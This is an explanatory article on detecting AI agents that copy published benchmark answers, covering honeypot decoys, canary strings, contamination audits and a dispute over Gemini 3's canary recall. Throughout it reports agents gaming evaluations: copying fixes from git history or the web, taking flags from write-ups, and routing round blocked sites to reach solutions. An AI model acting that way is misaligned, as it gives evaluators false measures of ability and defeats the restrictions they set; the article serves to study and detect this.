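# Planted canary and honeypot solutions for detecting agents that copy published work

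## Background: agents that search, solutions they can copy, and the planted test

A search-using agent is a language model that searches the web, opens pages and uses what it reads to do a task. Given a programming problem or an exam question, it may work out a solution itself or find a published one and submit that. A published solution is any answer, program, proof or transcript for a task that an agent can find, whether a person or another agent posted it. The difference between solving and copying matters most for benchmarks, the sets of tasks with known answers that developers use to measure what their models can do. One way to tell the two apart is to publish a solution with a deliberate oddity in it and check whether the oddity appears in the agent's work. Such a solution is called a decoy, or honeypot solution.

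### How text from a page gets into an answer

The agent works in a loop. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, break each turn of it into reasoning, an action and an observation. The model reads everything so far, writes some reasoning and chooses an action. The software around the model carries out the action and adds the result to the record, and the model reads the longer record and goes again. For a question $q$, the whole run looks like this:

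$$\mathcal{H}_T = \{q, (\tau_0, a_0, o_0), \dots, (\tau_T, a_T)\}$$

Here $\tau$ is a piece of reasoning, $a$ is an action and $o$ is what the action returned. The last action, $a_T$, is the answer. The growing record is the model's context, the text it works from when writing the next word.

Web search adds two actions to the loop. A search sends a query to a search engine and returns a ranked list of addresses, each with a short snippet. A visit opens one of those pages and puts its text, or a summary of it, into the context. Any solution on the page is then as available to the model as the question itself. In one run that Wang and colleagues reproduce, Tongyi Deep Research, an agent from Alibaba, was partway through reasoning about a medical exam question when it opened a page on the homework site Chegg that contained the answer. It dropped that reasoning and gave the answer from the page.

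Agents do not always use the solutions they come across, so a tester cannot conclude that an agent copied a solution just because it saw one. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) left complete solutions in the agents' working environments rather than on the web. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the agents came across the solution in 79–81% of runs but opened or ran it in 37–50%. These were open-weight models from 2025, and these rates may not hold for stronger ones. When the researchers raised one model's reasoning effort from low to high, its rate of use rose from 11% to 37%.

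### What lies within reach

Copies of the benchmarks are the most obvious source. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) found that agents retrieved test questions along with their answers from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets. Dataset owners can restrict access there, but anyone given access can upload an unrestricted copy, as happened with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. Medical exam questions have spread even further, and Wang and colleagues list question banks, exam-preparation sites and forums among the places that carry them.

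For programming tasks, the solution is often in a code repository. SWE-bench Verified asks agents to fix bugs in real open-source libraries, but the maintainers fixed those bugs long ago, so later versions of each library contain the solution. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards agency NIST, reported in late 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had downloaded a newer version of a library and read the fixed code. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026), in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, describe the same behavior in agents at Poolside, an AI developer. When they removed the later history from the local copy of each project, the agent looked on GitHub, and after they blocked GitHub, it tried package registries, web archives and the rival host Bitbucket, not always successfully. Some benchmarks also publish their own solutions. Epoch AI, a research institute that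 runs and documents benchmarks, noted that each of the 80 public tasks in the 2025 version of Terminal-Bench came with a human-verified solution script.

In a capture-the-flag contest, competitors break into a deliberately vulnerable system to recover a secret string, the flag. Many of them later post write-ups explaining how they did it. Cybench is a benchmark made from old contest challenges. In CAISI's logs, GPT-5 downloaded a write-up for one of these challenges, searched the text for the characters that begin a flag, and submitted what it found.

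The records of other agents are another possible source of solutions. Han and colleagues released the complete logs of their experiments so that others could audit them, and Adams and colleagues link to a public log in which GPT-5.4 searches for a speedrun of the text adventure *Zork I* to complete a benchmark task. Publishing logs is good research practice, but a log of a successful run is also a worked solution that a later agent given the same task could find.

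### Two routes to the same answer

When an agent's solution matches a published one, the agent may have copied it or reached it independently (convergence). An evaluator can't tell which from a correct answer alone. The flag that GPT-5 copied from the write-up is identical to the one it would have recovered by breaking into the system. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares the evaluator to an examiner with two students who both score 92%, one of whom reasoned through every question while the other had the answer key.

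Independent solvers are more likely to converge on the same solution when the task leaves them less freedom. Nearly all competent solvers of a multiple-choice question choose the same letter. A 300-line program involves hundreds of small choices about names, order and structure, and two people who write it separately will rarely make all the same ones. But programmers share textbooks and habits, as do models, so similarity in the conventional parts of a program is weak evidence of copying.

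A log of the agent's searches can show that it opened a particular page, but that does not always settle whether it cheated. On a Terminal-Bench task about rendering images, Poolside's agent found a small, related renderer on its author's website and worked from it. Adams and colleagues judged that this program had inspired the task but was not a direct copy of it, and they could not say outright that the agent had cheated.

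An agent can also reproduce a published answer without searching. Training contamination occurs when test material enters a model's training data, so that the model can recall the answer. Han and colleagues cite GSM1k, a set of school arithmetic problems that researchers wrote to resemble GSM8K, a popular public set. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had been trained on some of the old ones. Search-time contamination occurs when an agent finds test material or its answers through search during a test. Han and colleagues show a case in which Sonar Deep Research, an agent from Perplexity, worked out an answer to a question from Humanity's Last Exam, then found a copy of the exam with a different answer and used that one instead.

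Training-data contamination and search-time contamination need different remedies. A benchmark that postdates the model cannot have been in its training data, but, as CAISI points out, an agent can still look up the answers. Angulo and colleagues conclude that search-time contamination belongs to a particular run, so the same benchmark may be clean in a run without network access and compromised in a run with it. Decoys are mainly a tool for detecting search-time contamination. However, a decoy that stays online long enough may end up in the training data of a later model, which could then reproduce it without searching.

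### A planted test from start to finish

The term honeypot comes from computer security, where it means a fake machine, file or password that no legitimate user has reason to touch. Honeypots are useful because any contact with one is suspicious in itself, a principle that *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) credits to the security researcher Lance Spitzner. This principle fails on the open web, because a search engine may rank the decoy first, and an agent that opens the top result has done nothing suspicious. The tester therefore has to look for reproduction, meaning something from the decoy that reappears in the agent's work.

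Three kinds of planted content serve this purpose:

- A canary string is a unique random string that somebody puts in a document so that others can filter the document out of training data or recognise it later.
- A marked decoy is a correct solution with arbitrary, distinctive features that an independent solver would be unlikely to produce.
- A flawed decoy is a solution with a deliberate, specific error.

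In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) describe canaries as hidden random values that an honest solver has no reason to see. They want evaluators to put canaries in everything an agent might read during a test, not only in training data. *ContextLeak* (2025) uses similar canaries for a different problem, text leaking out of a model's prompt. Its canaries are random hexadecimal characters, rare words, and false statements, such as that the sun rises in the west.

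Suppose a tester invents a task: given the arrival and departure times, in minutes, of every ship that uses a harbour in a year, write a program that finds the fewest berths needed so that no ship has to wait. The usual method is to sort all the times and keep a running count of the ships in port. To make a marked decoy, the tester writes a program that uses this method but includes one pointless step, adding 417 to every time before sorting. All the times shift by the same amount, so the same ships overlap and the answer stays correct.

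The tester posts the task and the program on a web page and waits until search engines list it. The agent then does the task 100 times with search available and 100 times with search available except for that page. Afterwards the tester checks the 200 programs for the number 417. If it appears in 30 programs from the unblocked runs and in none from the blocked runs, copying is by far the most likely explanation. If it also appears in the blocked runs, another site may have reposted the program, the program may have been in the model's training data, or 417 may be a less arbitrary number than the tester thought.

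Blocking one page makes a cleaner comparison than turning search off, because an agent without search also loses all its other sources and may write different programs for that reason alone. Han and colleagues made both comparisons with real leaked answers, running agents with no search and with only Hugging Face blocked.

To make a flawed decoy, the tester changes the program so that it ignores any ship that stays for exactly 417 minutes. The program still gives the right number of berths on most inputs, but it gives too few when many such ships are in port at once. Any program that has copied the error does the same. The error has to be unusual. If the decoy instead required two berths when one ship leaves at noon and another arrives at noon, a match would be little evidence of copying, because many solvers would make that choice on their own.

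No published trial appears to have run this test with flawed solutions on the open web. The nearest evidence comes from closed settings. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a test case whose absurd reference answer exposed agents that were reading saved answer files, since no sensible analysis would have produced that answer. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a security agent named ARTEX presented a planted fake value as a genuine finding in 30 of 110 valid runs. Neither case involved copying a solution from the web, but the ARTEX result shows that an agent can pass planted falsehoods along.

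How much a match should count depends on the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of a match if the agent copied, divided by the probability of a match if it did not:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{copied})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{not copied})}$$

Suppose an agent that copies the harbour program keeps the 417 in 80% of cases, while an agent that does not copy would write it in one program in 1,000. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.8 / 0.001, or 800. A copier might also keep the mistake about noon 80% of the time, but perhaps 20% of independent solvers make it too, so the ratio falls to 4. Nearly every copier and 90% of independent solvers would give a plain correct answer, so its ratio is about 1.1. A ratio of exactly 1 would mean that the match gives no information about copying. These figures are invented. In a real test, the tester has to estimate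 both probabilities and then combine the ratio with a prior estimate of how common copying is.

The baseline rate, in the bottom half of the fraction, has to cover every way a match could occur without copying, including coincidence, recall from training and a bug in the checking script. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) therefore treats a canary match as an alarm that calls for an investigation. The top half has to allow for copying that leaves no match. An agent may read the harbour program, rewrite it in its own style and drop the 417, so a program without the mark may still be a copy.

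### When copying is a problem

In ordinary work, looking up a known solution, such as a standard sorting method, is usually the right thing to do. Adams and colleagues count recognising that a new problem resembles a solved one as a key skill in software engineering. Copying invalidates a test only when the test is meant to measure solving. According to NIST, the validity of a measurement depends on whether the agent went against the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood the rules to be. Similarly, Angulo and colleagues say that prior access to an answer becomes contamination when it lets the system reach the score without using the ability that the score is claimed to show.

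The tester therefore has to decide in advance which lookups to allow. Terminal-Bench 3.0, released in 2026, gives agents the open internet but tells them not to look for solutions or hints specific to the task. Its makers call this instruction "surprisingly effective". Adams and colleagues tried a similar instruction on a version of their model that was especially prone to copying, and found that it reduced the copying but didn't stop it. Under such a rule, an agent with the harbour task could read the manual for a sorting function but not use the tester's page, so a 417 in its program would be evidence that it had broken the rule.

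## What search logs show about copying, and what they leave undecided

Most of what researchers know about copying by search-using agents comes from real leaks rather than decoys. An auditor reads the log of a finished run and checks whether any page the agent retrieved contained the answer to the task. This shows whether a published answer reached the agent, but not whether the agent copied or depended on it.

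An agent can copy a retrieved answer without depending on it. Dependence means that the agent would have failed without the answer. If a strong agent pastes in a published fix for a bug it could have fixed itself, its score doesn't depend on the copying. Evaluators care mainly about dependence when they want an accurate score, and about copying when they want to know whether the agent obeyed a ban on looking up solutions.

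### How often agents retrieve published answers

In May and June 2025, Han and colleagues ran three Perplexity search agents (Sonar Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Deep Research) on Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA. SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions. GPQA has graduate-level science questions, which each agent attempted four times. All three benchmarks test what a model knows or can work out, not how well it searches.

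The check for leaks was a few lines of code that flagged a question if the address of any retrieved page contained "huggingface" and a short name for the benchmark, such as "gpqa". By this measure, the agents retrieved a copy of the benchmark on about 3.4% of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, 1.0–1.2% from SimpleQA and 1.9–4.2% from GPQA. Because the code never opens a page, it can wrongly flag a Hugging Face address that contains the word "athlete", which includes "hle", the short name for Humanity's Last Exam. It also misses copies on other sites and copies on Hugging Face under an unexpected name. Missed copies are probably the larger problem, and Han and colleagues acknowledge it.

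They also tried agents built on Claude, Gemini and OpenAI models, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. They guessed that these agents' search tools could not read the site's dataset previews. This result is little evidence about whether the same agents find answers elsewhere. A year later, Wang and colleagues found that one of them, Gemini Deep Research, had visited a page with both the question and its answer for 60 of the first 100 questions in MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions.

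Wang and colleagues looked at what the pages contained as well as where they were. They distinguish three types of leak and built a detector for each:

- In benchmark metadata leakage, a search returns an address that points to the benchmark or to a site that hosts exam questions. The detector compares addresses with a list of patterns. The list is broad: it includes all of GitHub and any address containing the word "test".
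- In question-context leakage, a page contains the wording of the question, or the passage it came from, but no answer. The detector finds the longest stretch of text that the page and the question share and divides its length by the length of the question.
- In explicit answer leakage, a page contains both the question and the correct answer. Here the detector is a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with instructions to report a leak only if it finds long verbatim stretches of the question with the answer attached.

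The answer detector did well when checked against human annotators. On a sample from Medbullets, a set of practice questions for the US exams, every leak it reported was real (100% precision), and it caught 83.3% of the leaks the annotators had found (recall). On MedQA its precision was about 95%, and the researchers did not measure its recall.

In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues ran Tongyi Deep Research on 6,803 questions from six medical and biological benchmarks. The table below combines the counts and accuracies they report. Its last column covers questions for which the agent's searches returned a suspicious address but the agent found neither the question nor the answer.

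| Benchmark | Questions | Answer leaked | Accuracy, answer leaked | Accuracy, suspicious address only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) | 97% | 88% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 42 (7.7%) | 98% | 95% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) | 95% | 84% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) | 74% | 44% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology and chemistry | 149 | 3 (2.0%) | 100% | 27% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3.0%) | 89% | 80% |

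MedMCQA, which uses questions from Indian medical entrance exams, is by far the most exposed to leaks. The other benchmarks have few leaks, and the 100% accuracy after a leak on Humanity's Last Exam is based on three questions. Wang and colleagues write that accuracy exceeds 95% after a leak regardless of difficulty, but on MedXpertQA, which has ten options per question, the agent got only 17 of 23 right.

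Early counts of copying on programming and security tasks were low. CAISI built a tool that uses a language model to search its old evaluation logs, and people checked every successful case it flagged. On the 40 challenges of Cybench, GPT-5 solved three by finding the solution online, and o3 solved one that way. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o3 looked up newer code twice, and none of the other four models did. CAISI warns that the tool may have missed cases, and that the logs were collected for other purposes, with different numbers of attempts per model. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites an audit with broadly similar results, in which 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs (3.4%) had used public write-ups or overwritten the tests.

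Audits from 2026 found far more copying. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, examined 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, another set of tasks from real software projects. In 57% of the runs, the agent found the published fix on the web and reproduced it nearly word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the git history, the record of a project's versions, which came with the task.

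Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited 3,810 successful runs at Scale AI. They counted a run as a violation only if there was evidence that the agent had knowingly used an illegitimate shortcut in a way that was relevant to the grade. On SWE-bench Pro, the share of tasks with violations rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for the later Claude Fable 5, and from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For the newest models, it fell to 11% for Claude Fable 5.1 and zero for GPT-6 Astra.

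The setups differed too much for these figures to serve as a history of how models behave. Luo and colleagues did not equalise access to the network or to git history, and they decline to attribute the recent fall in violations to better-behaved models. Many of the violations came through git history, so the figures are only partly evidence about search. The newest models also passed fewer of the tasks that had an easy shortcut, but that explains only a little of the fall for Fable 5.1. On the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, it had violations on four, while Fable 5 had violations on 24.

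### Retrieving an answer and depending on it

Researchers can estimate how much an agent depends on leaks by comparing its accuracy on questions with and without them. In the study by Han and colleagues, Sonar Pro did over 10 points better on the leaked questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and Sonar Deep Research did 20 points better. On SimpleQA, Sonar Pro and Sonar Reasoning Pro got every leaked question right. On GPQA, accuracy was slightly lower on the leaked questions.

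These comparisons are only fair if the two groups of questions are equally hard. Wang and colleagues state this as an assumption, but their results give reason to doubt it. On MedMCQA, the agent scored 90% on questions for which no suspicious address came up, and only 62% on the 115 questions for which it found the wording but no answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra context may be an unreliable guide. Alternatively, agents may search for a question's exact wording when they are stuck. The leaks would then cluster on the hard questions, and a simple comparison would understate their effect.

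The paper's main figure, Wang and colleagues' claim that leaks inflate performance by up to 4% on the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, has the same weakness. It matches the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 with no suspicious address (20.8%). The same subtraction on MedQA and MedMCQA gives a negative number, which would mean that leaks lowered the score.

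Comparing an agent's answers before and after a leak within a single run avoids the problem, since the question stays the same. Wang and colleagues recorded the agent's tentative answer at the turn when it encountered a leaked answer and again at the next turn. The share of correct answers rose from 19% to 79% across 769 such cases on MedMCQA, and from 8% to 90% across 39 on MedQA. Part of this rise would have happened anyway, because the researchers counted a turn with no answer as wrong and many agents had presumably not yet answered.

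They therefore also used a Cox model, a method from medical statistics for estimating how an event changes the chance of some outcome at each later moment. It has the form

$$\frac{h(t)}{h_0(t)} = \prod_{k=1}^{3} e^{\beta_k x_k(t)}$$

where $h(t)$ is the chance that an agent which has not yet reached the correct answer reaches it at turn $t$, $h_0(t)$ is that chance when there has been no leak, and each $x_k$ switches from 0 to 1 once the $k$-th type of leak has occurred. The quantity $e^{\beta_k}$ is the factor by which that type multiplies the chance. For explicit answers it ranged from 2.2 to 8.9 across the six benchmarks, although the estimate for Medbullets narrowly missed statistical significance. For suspicious addresses alone it was below 1 on five of the six. An auditor who relies on addresses, as Han and colleagues did, is therefore using a poor sign of whether the agent gained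 anything.

The most direct test is to block the leaked source and rerun the same questions. When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. Blocking the site also revealed an effect for Sonar Deep Research on GPQA that the comparison between questions had missed. If the 15% is in percentage points, the drop is about half a point across all of Humanity's Last Exam, because only 3.4% of the questions were affected. That is small, but Han and colleagues point out that o3 and o4-mini differed by only 2.2 points on that exam.

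Han and colleagues also limited search to pages published before each benchmark's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA were lower than with normal search, so later pages had evidently helped, whether by repeating the questions or in some legitimate way. This result is suggestive at best because the date filter relied on incomplete information about when pages appeared.

Reruns by other groups show that agents can retrieve leaked answers without depending on them. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, 8 of 11 flagged answers on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, stayed correct after the company removed the leaks. Anthropic's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is 5 of 11. Gemini Deep Research encountered leaked answers for 60 of 100 MedQA questions but could answer nearly all of them without search, scoring 97% without it and 99% with it.

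The website gmagazine reports that in Cursor's audit, 63% of Opus 4.8 Max's successes on SWE-bench Pro involved retrieving the fix, and that the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when Cursor sealed off the git history and the internet. If all the retrieved successes had depended on retrieval, the score would have dropped to about 32%. It fell by only about a quarter as much, so as a rough estimate, the model could perhaps have written three in four of those fixes without retrieving them. The share may be higher, since an agent without the internet also loses documentation that it could properly have used.

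An agent's success can also depend almost entirely on copying. In one task from the audit by Luo and colleagues, the agent must reconstruct the description file of an industrial robot. Three models had passed by downloading an existing description. After the researchers blocked network access, they gave each model three more attempts, and only one of the nine succeeded.

If an answer stays correct on a rerun, the agent may have found it by another route. Luo and colleagues sealed the git history in one SWE-bench Pro task and confirmed that the original trick no longer worked, but another copy of the protected material remained in the environment, and one of seven new attempts read it. Even a perfectly sealed rerun establishes only that the agent can do the task, so all eight of Opus 4.6's answers that stayed correct may have been copied in the original run.

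### Where logs fall short

An auditor first needs access to the log. Tongyi Deep Research exposes its queries, the pages it visited and its reasoning, which is one reason Wang and colleagues used it for their main experiment. For the commercial agents, they had only the final answers, summaries and a list of visited addresses. They had to match the questions against the pages and check by hand for exposed answers, which can reveal a leak but not what the agent did with it.

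In some cases, a full log shows copying clearly enough that no decoy is needed. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.8 downloaded the public repository for a SWE-bench Pro task, searched its history for the commit with the fix, and put the solution files straight into its submission. In another run, from the audit by Luo and colleagues, the agent fetched a public test file, asked for its "verbatim" source, and then wrote a file with the same structure and expected values.

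Copying is harder to judge when the agent reads a solution and then writes its own version. Auditors often look for shared text, and how much they find depends on the measure. In *Agent2World* (2025), a web-searching agent helps write programs that simulate simple environments. The system's developers searched everything the agent had retrieved for runs of ten tokens (words or pieces of words) that also occurred in the reference solutions, and found none on three benchmarks. This is decent evidence that the agent had not retrieved the solutions word for word, but a page containing the same program with different variable names could have passed the check.

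Language models can read transcripts for meaning, but they are unreliable at auditing them. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) had two models scan 1,081 transcripts for signs that an agent had gained access to the answer, then compared the results with human graders' judgments on a sample. GPT-5.4 caught 70% of the cases the graders had identified, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 42%. GPT-5.4 also raised many false alarms, and its scores imply that only about four in ten of its flags were right. These figures cover all kinds of access, including answers left in the task's own files, so performance on web lookups alone could be better or worse.

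Graders also had trouble deciding whether some runs broke the rules. In CVE-Bench, a test of hacking skills, Claude Opus 4.6 needed the secret key of a program named D-Tale and wrote it down, apparently from memory, without having looked for it during the run. Both scanners flagged this, but neither their results nor the human grader's review settled whether it was a violation or a fair use of public knowledge. Two of the researchers in Luo and colleagues' audit independently labelled 39 runs and disagreed about whether the pass was legitimate in five of them, with the same researcher being stricter each time.

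### What a planted solution adds

Wang and colleagues found a small natural version of the planted test. Websites that repost multiple-choice questions sometimes list the options in a different order, which could mislead Tongyi Deep Research at first, though it often corrected itself a turn or two later. Suppose the right answer is option B in the benchmark and option D on a website. If the agent reads the website and answers D, its mistake suggests that it copied the answer from there. With enough such mistakes, an evaluator could detect copying from the answers alone.

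Deliberately changing the published answer gives a much stronger test of copying. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, did this with HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia. They argue that a suspicious log is evidence only of exposure, and that blocking a source can change the rest of the search, so they kept the source and changed its content. Each model answered the same questions under three conditions. In the clean condition, it had only the evidence that the benchmark allows. In the gold condition, one document also contained a sentence giving the correct answer. In the sham condition, that sentence instead gave a wrong answer of the same type and similar length.

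The key quantity is the difference in success between the gold and sham conditions:

$$\Delta_{GS} = \mathrm{E}[Y^G - Y^S]$$

Here $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. If the extra sentence only changed how the model approached the task, the right and wrong versions of it should lead to correct answers equally often, so the difference should be near zero.

| Model | Clean | Gold | Sham | Gold minus sham |
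|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% | 25.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% | 23.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% | 19.1 points |

All three models followed the planted value often enough to change their scores substantially. They also scored 7 to 8 points lower in the sham condition than in the clean one, which suggests that a planted error sometimes replaced an answer they would have got right. For example, when asked who wrote the screenplay for Alain Resnais's second film, a model correctly answered Alain Robbe-Grillet when the added sentence contained his name, but gave the substitute name when the sentence contained that instead.

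The method also picked up influence that inspecting pages one at a time would miss. Luo and Peng built a detector that scores each retrieved document by how much of both the question and the model's answer it contains. When one document gave the answer outright, the detector separated copied successes from honest ones with scores of 0.93 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They then split the information between two documents, one linking the question to a meaningless code and the other linking the code to the answer. The detector's scores fell to 0.38 and 0.14 for the two models they tested, yet those models still did 11.8 and 14.6 points better with the correct value than with the wrong one.

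This experiment closely resembles the decoy test, but it used a closed collection of documents, short factual answers and small models from 2024. None of the models searched the open web or copied a program. Luo and Peng also had to run every question several times to measure an average effect, and they warn that this average cannot prove what happened in any single run.

A distinctive planted solution can offer evidence about a single run, even when the agent's developer keeps the log private. It can also expose copying by an agent that would have solved the task anyway. Rerunning the task with the page blocked would miss this copying, because the score would stay the same. If the agent submits the harbour program with its pointless 417, that is evidence of copying even if the agent could have written a correct program without help.

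## Canary strings in benchmarks

Benchmark makers already plant marks in their data, usually canary strings, mainly to deal with training contamination. The practice goes back to BIG-bench (the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark), a collection of tasks for language models released in 2022. According to the blog post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, one hexadecimal string was meant to appear in every task and in any discussion of the benchmark. AI developers could then find and remove every document in their training data that contained the string.

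The short jmason.ie blog note *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) compares the canary string to EICAR, a harmless file that antivirus makers have agreed to treat as a virus. Both work only if the people who write the filters cooperate.

According to *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, auditors also check whether a model can reproduce the string. A model that can reproduce a long random string has almost certainly seen it before.

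Researchers also use the word "canary" for other planted items. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* distinguishes two of them. In 2019 work by Carlini and colleagues, the canary is a secret sequence that researchers put into training data to measure how much a model memorises. In Wahi's test, the canary is the task with the absurd reference answer. A benchmark's canary string differs from both because its makers hope no model will learn it.

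Suppose the harbour task from the earlier example belongs to a benchmark with this canary:

`7c1e04b9-52da-4f36-9a8d-e03b61c7f25a`

The string is invented, since a page that prints a real canary may end up in a developer's filter. It has the format of a version-4 identifier, a standard kind of random label with 32 hexadecimal digits. These make 128 bits, but the format fixes six of them, which leaves 122 random bits. The chance of guessing the string in one attempt is therefore

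$$P = 2^{-122} \approx 1.9 \times 10^{-37}$$

A program that had made a billion random guesses a second since the Big Bang would have had about a 1 in 12 billion chance of guessing the canary string. Reproducing only part of the string is also informative, because random guessing would get the first eight hexadecimal digits right about once in 4.3 billion attempts.

### Filtering documents out of training data

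The benchmark's creators generate a canary string once and add it to every file, with a line asking developers not to train on the file. A developer's crawler may later download one of these files along with billions of web pages. Before training, a program checks each document against a list of known canary strings and discards any document that contains one. This check takes little compute, and the developer needs to know only the benchmark's string.

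The filter misses any copy that lacks the canary string. The string is not part of the question, so someone who pastes the harbour task into a forum or a question bank has no reason to include it. A developer could also accidentally separate the canary from the task by splitting long files before filtering, then discarding only the piece containing the canary.

Paraphrased test questions also get past filters, and they can do as much damage as exact copies. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on reworded test questions raised a fairly small 13-billion-parameter model to the level of GPT-4. Software that looks for overlapping text can miss them, and a canary filter will miss them unless whoever rewrote the questions kept the string.

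A developer also has to know which strings to look for. Many later benchmarks solved this by building their canaries around BIG-bench's, so that a filter for the original string would also catch theirs. This protects a small benchmark that no developer has heard of, but it makes auditing harder. If twenty benchmarks share a string and a model recites it, an auditor cannot tell which benchmark the model has seen. A shared part followed by a part unique to the benchmark would work for both filtering and auditing, as long as auditors require the model to recite the unique part.

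Developers don't have to filter out text that contains canary strings, and outsiders can rarely find out whether they did. Angulo and colleagues audited 38 system cards, benchmark papers and third-party evaluations for disclosures about contamination. They found that 21% mentioned controls to keep test items out of the training data, and only 5% reported those controls fully.

The filter also discards pages that quote the canary but contain no test material, such as articles about canaries. Developers lose very little from this, and BIG-bench's creators wanted discussions of the benchmark kept out of training data anyway. These pages are a bigger problem for the reproduction test.

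### Asking a model to reproduce the string

To run the test, an auditor first turns off the model's search and other tools, because a model with web access could look the string up. The auditor then names the benchmark and asks for its canary, or supplies the first few digits and asks for the rest. It helps to try several wordings, and to ask for the canary of a made-up benchmark to see how readily the model produces a plausible-looking string that it can't have memorized.

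A model that reproduces the real string is very unlikely to have done so by chance. It learned the string from some document, but that document may have been a forum thread about canaries rather than a test file. If developers remove benchmark questions from the training data but leave such threads in, their models will be able to reproduce the string without having been trained on the test.

Failure to reproduce the string is even weaker evidence. The model may have trained on copies without the string, encountered it too few times to memorise it, or memorised it but refused to output it.

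Whether a model counts as having memorised a canary can depend on how the auditor measures it. *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts* (2026) tested this with small models that learned planted canaries and were then trained further. One measure was whether the model's most likely continuation matched the canary. The other was how much probability the model gave to the canary's hexadecimal digits when given the correct preceding text. In two settings for Llama 3.2 1B, after 5,000 steps of further training, the first measure had fallen to 37% in one and zero in the other, while the second measure had barely changed. An auditor who used only the first measure would have concluded that the model had lost much of its memory of the canary.

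Only the developer and others with access to the probabilities can use the second measure. For most commercial models, outsiders have to rely on what the model writes.

Several models have recited BIG-bench's canary string. In October 2024, jmason.ie noted that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4-base, the version of GPT-4 before its training as a chatbot, could do this. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports the same for Claude 3 Opus and two models from late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

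For GPT-4-base, there is better evidence of contamination than the canary string. In a test of 19 BIG-bench tasks, quoted in the jmason.ie note, the model perfectly recalled large portions of the code for four, including the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles. A forum thread about canaries could explain why a model knows the string, but is much less likely to explain why it knows a task's code, so at least some BIG-bench files were evidently in the training data.

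The four recalled tasks do not support the note's further claim that memorisation explains why language models do so well on benchmarks. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026), a paper on detecting contamination from a model's internal activity, cites Magar and Schwartz's distinction between memorisation and exploitation. A model memorises a test item when it stores it, and exploits the item when the stored copy changes its answer. Magar and Schwartz found that a model can memorise an item without exploiting it. To show that contamination raised a score, an auditor would need a comparison like the one between GSM8K and the newly written GSM1k.

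### The dispute over Gemini 3

In November 2025, the blog post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reported that Gemini 3 Pro could reliably output the BIG-bench canary, and inferred that Google had probably trained the model on a broad set of benchmark data.

The follow-up, *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, reports a reply from Dave Orr of Google, who confirmed that the company chooses not to filter by canary and uses other methods. The author considered those methods weaker and listed three kinds of text that they would let through:

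- benchmarks that Google had not thought to exclude
- blog posts with a canary in them that show a model reasoning through benchmark problems
- a discussion among ornithologists of the answer to a benchmark question about hummingbirds

A commenter who claimed direct knowledge of Gemini disagreed, writing that Google's filter looks for the text of benchmark questions, so it should catch both the blog posts and the hummingbird discussion with or without a canary. The commenter considered this stronger than a canary filter, but added that "if it were up to me I would do both".

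The commenter has the stronger argument about copies. A question pasted into a forum usually loses its canary, but a filter that searches for the question's text can still catch it. The hummingbird example gives the other side little support, because ornithologists arguing about a bird are unlikely to include a canary string. If they don't quote the question either, both the canary filter and the question filter will miss their discussion.

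A filter based on question text needs the questions, so it would miss benchmarks that Google has not listed. A filter for BIG-bench's string would catch even an obscure benchmark that had built its own canary around that string. The commenter's reply does not address unlisted benchmarks, which are the best reason for using both filters.

If Google leaves in pages that contain the canary but removes those that contain test questions, Gemini 3 would be expected to know the string, and its reciting it is weak evidence that it has seen the questions. Outsiders have only the commenter's word for how well the filter works, and the commenter described it as pretty good rather than perfect. A fairer test would be to give the model the first halves of BIG-bench questions, with search off, and compare how well it completes their wording with how well it completes similar questions that nobody has published.

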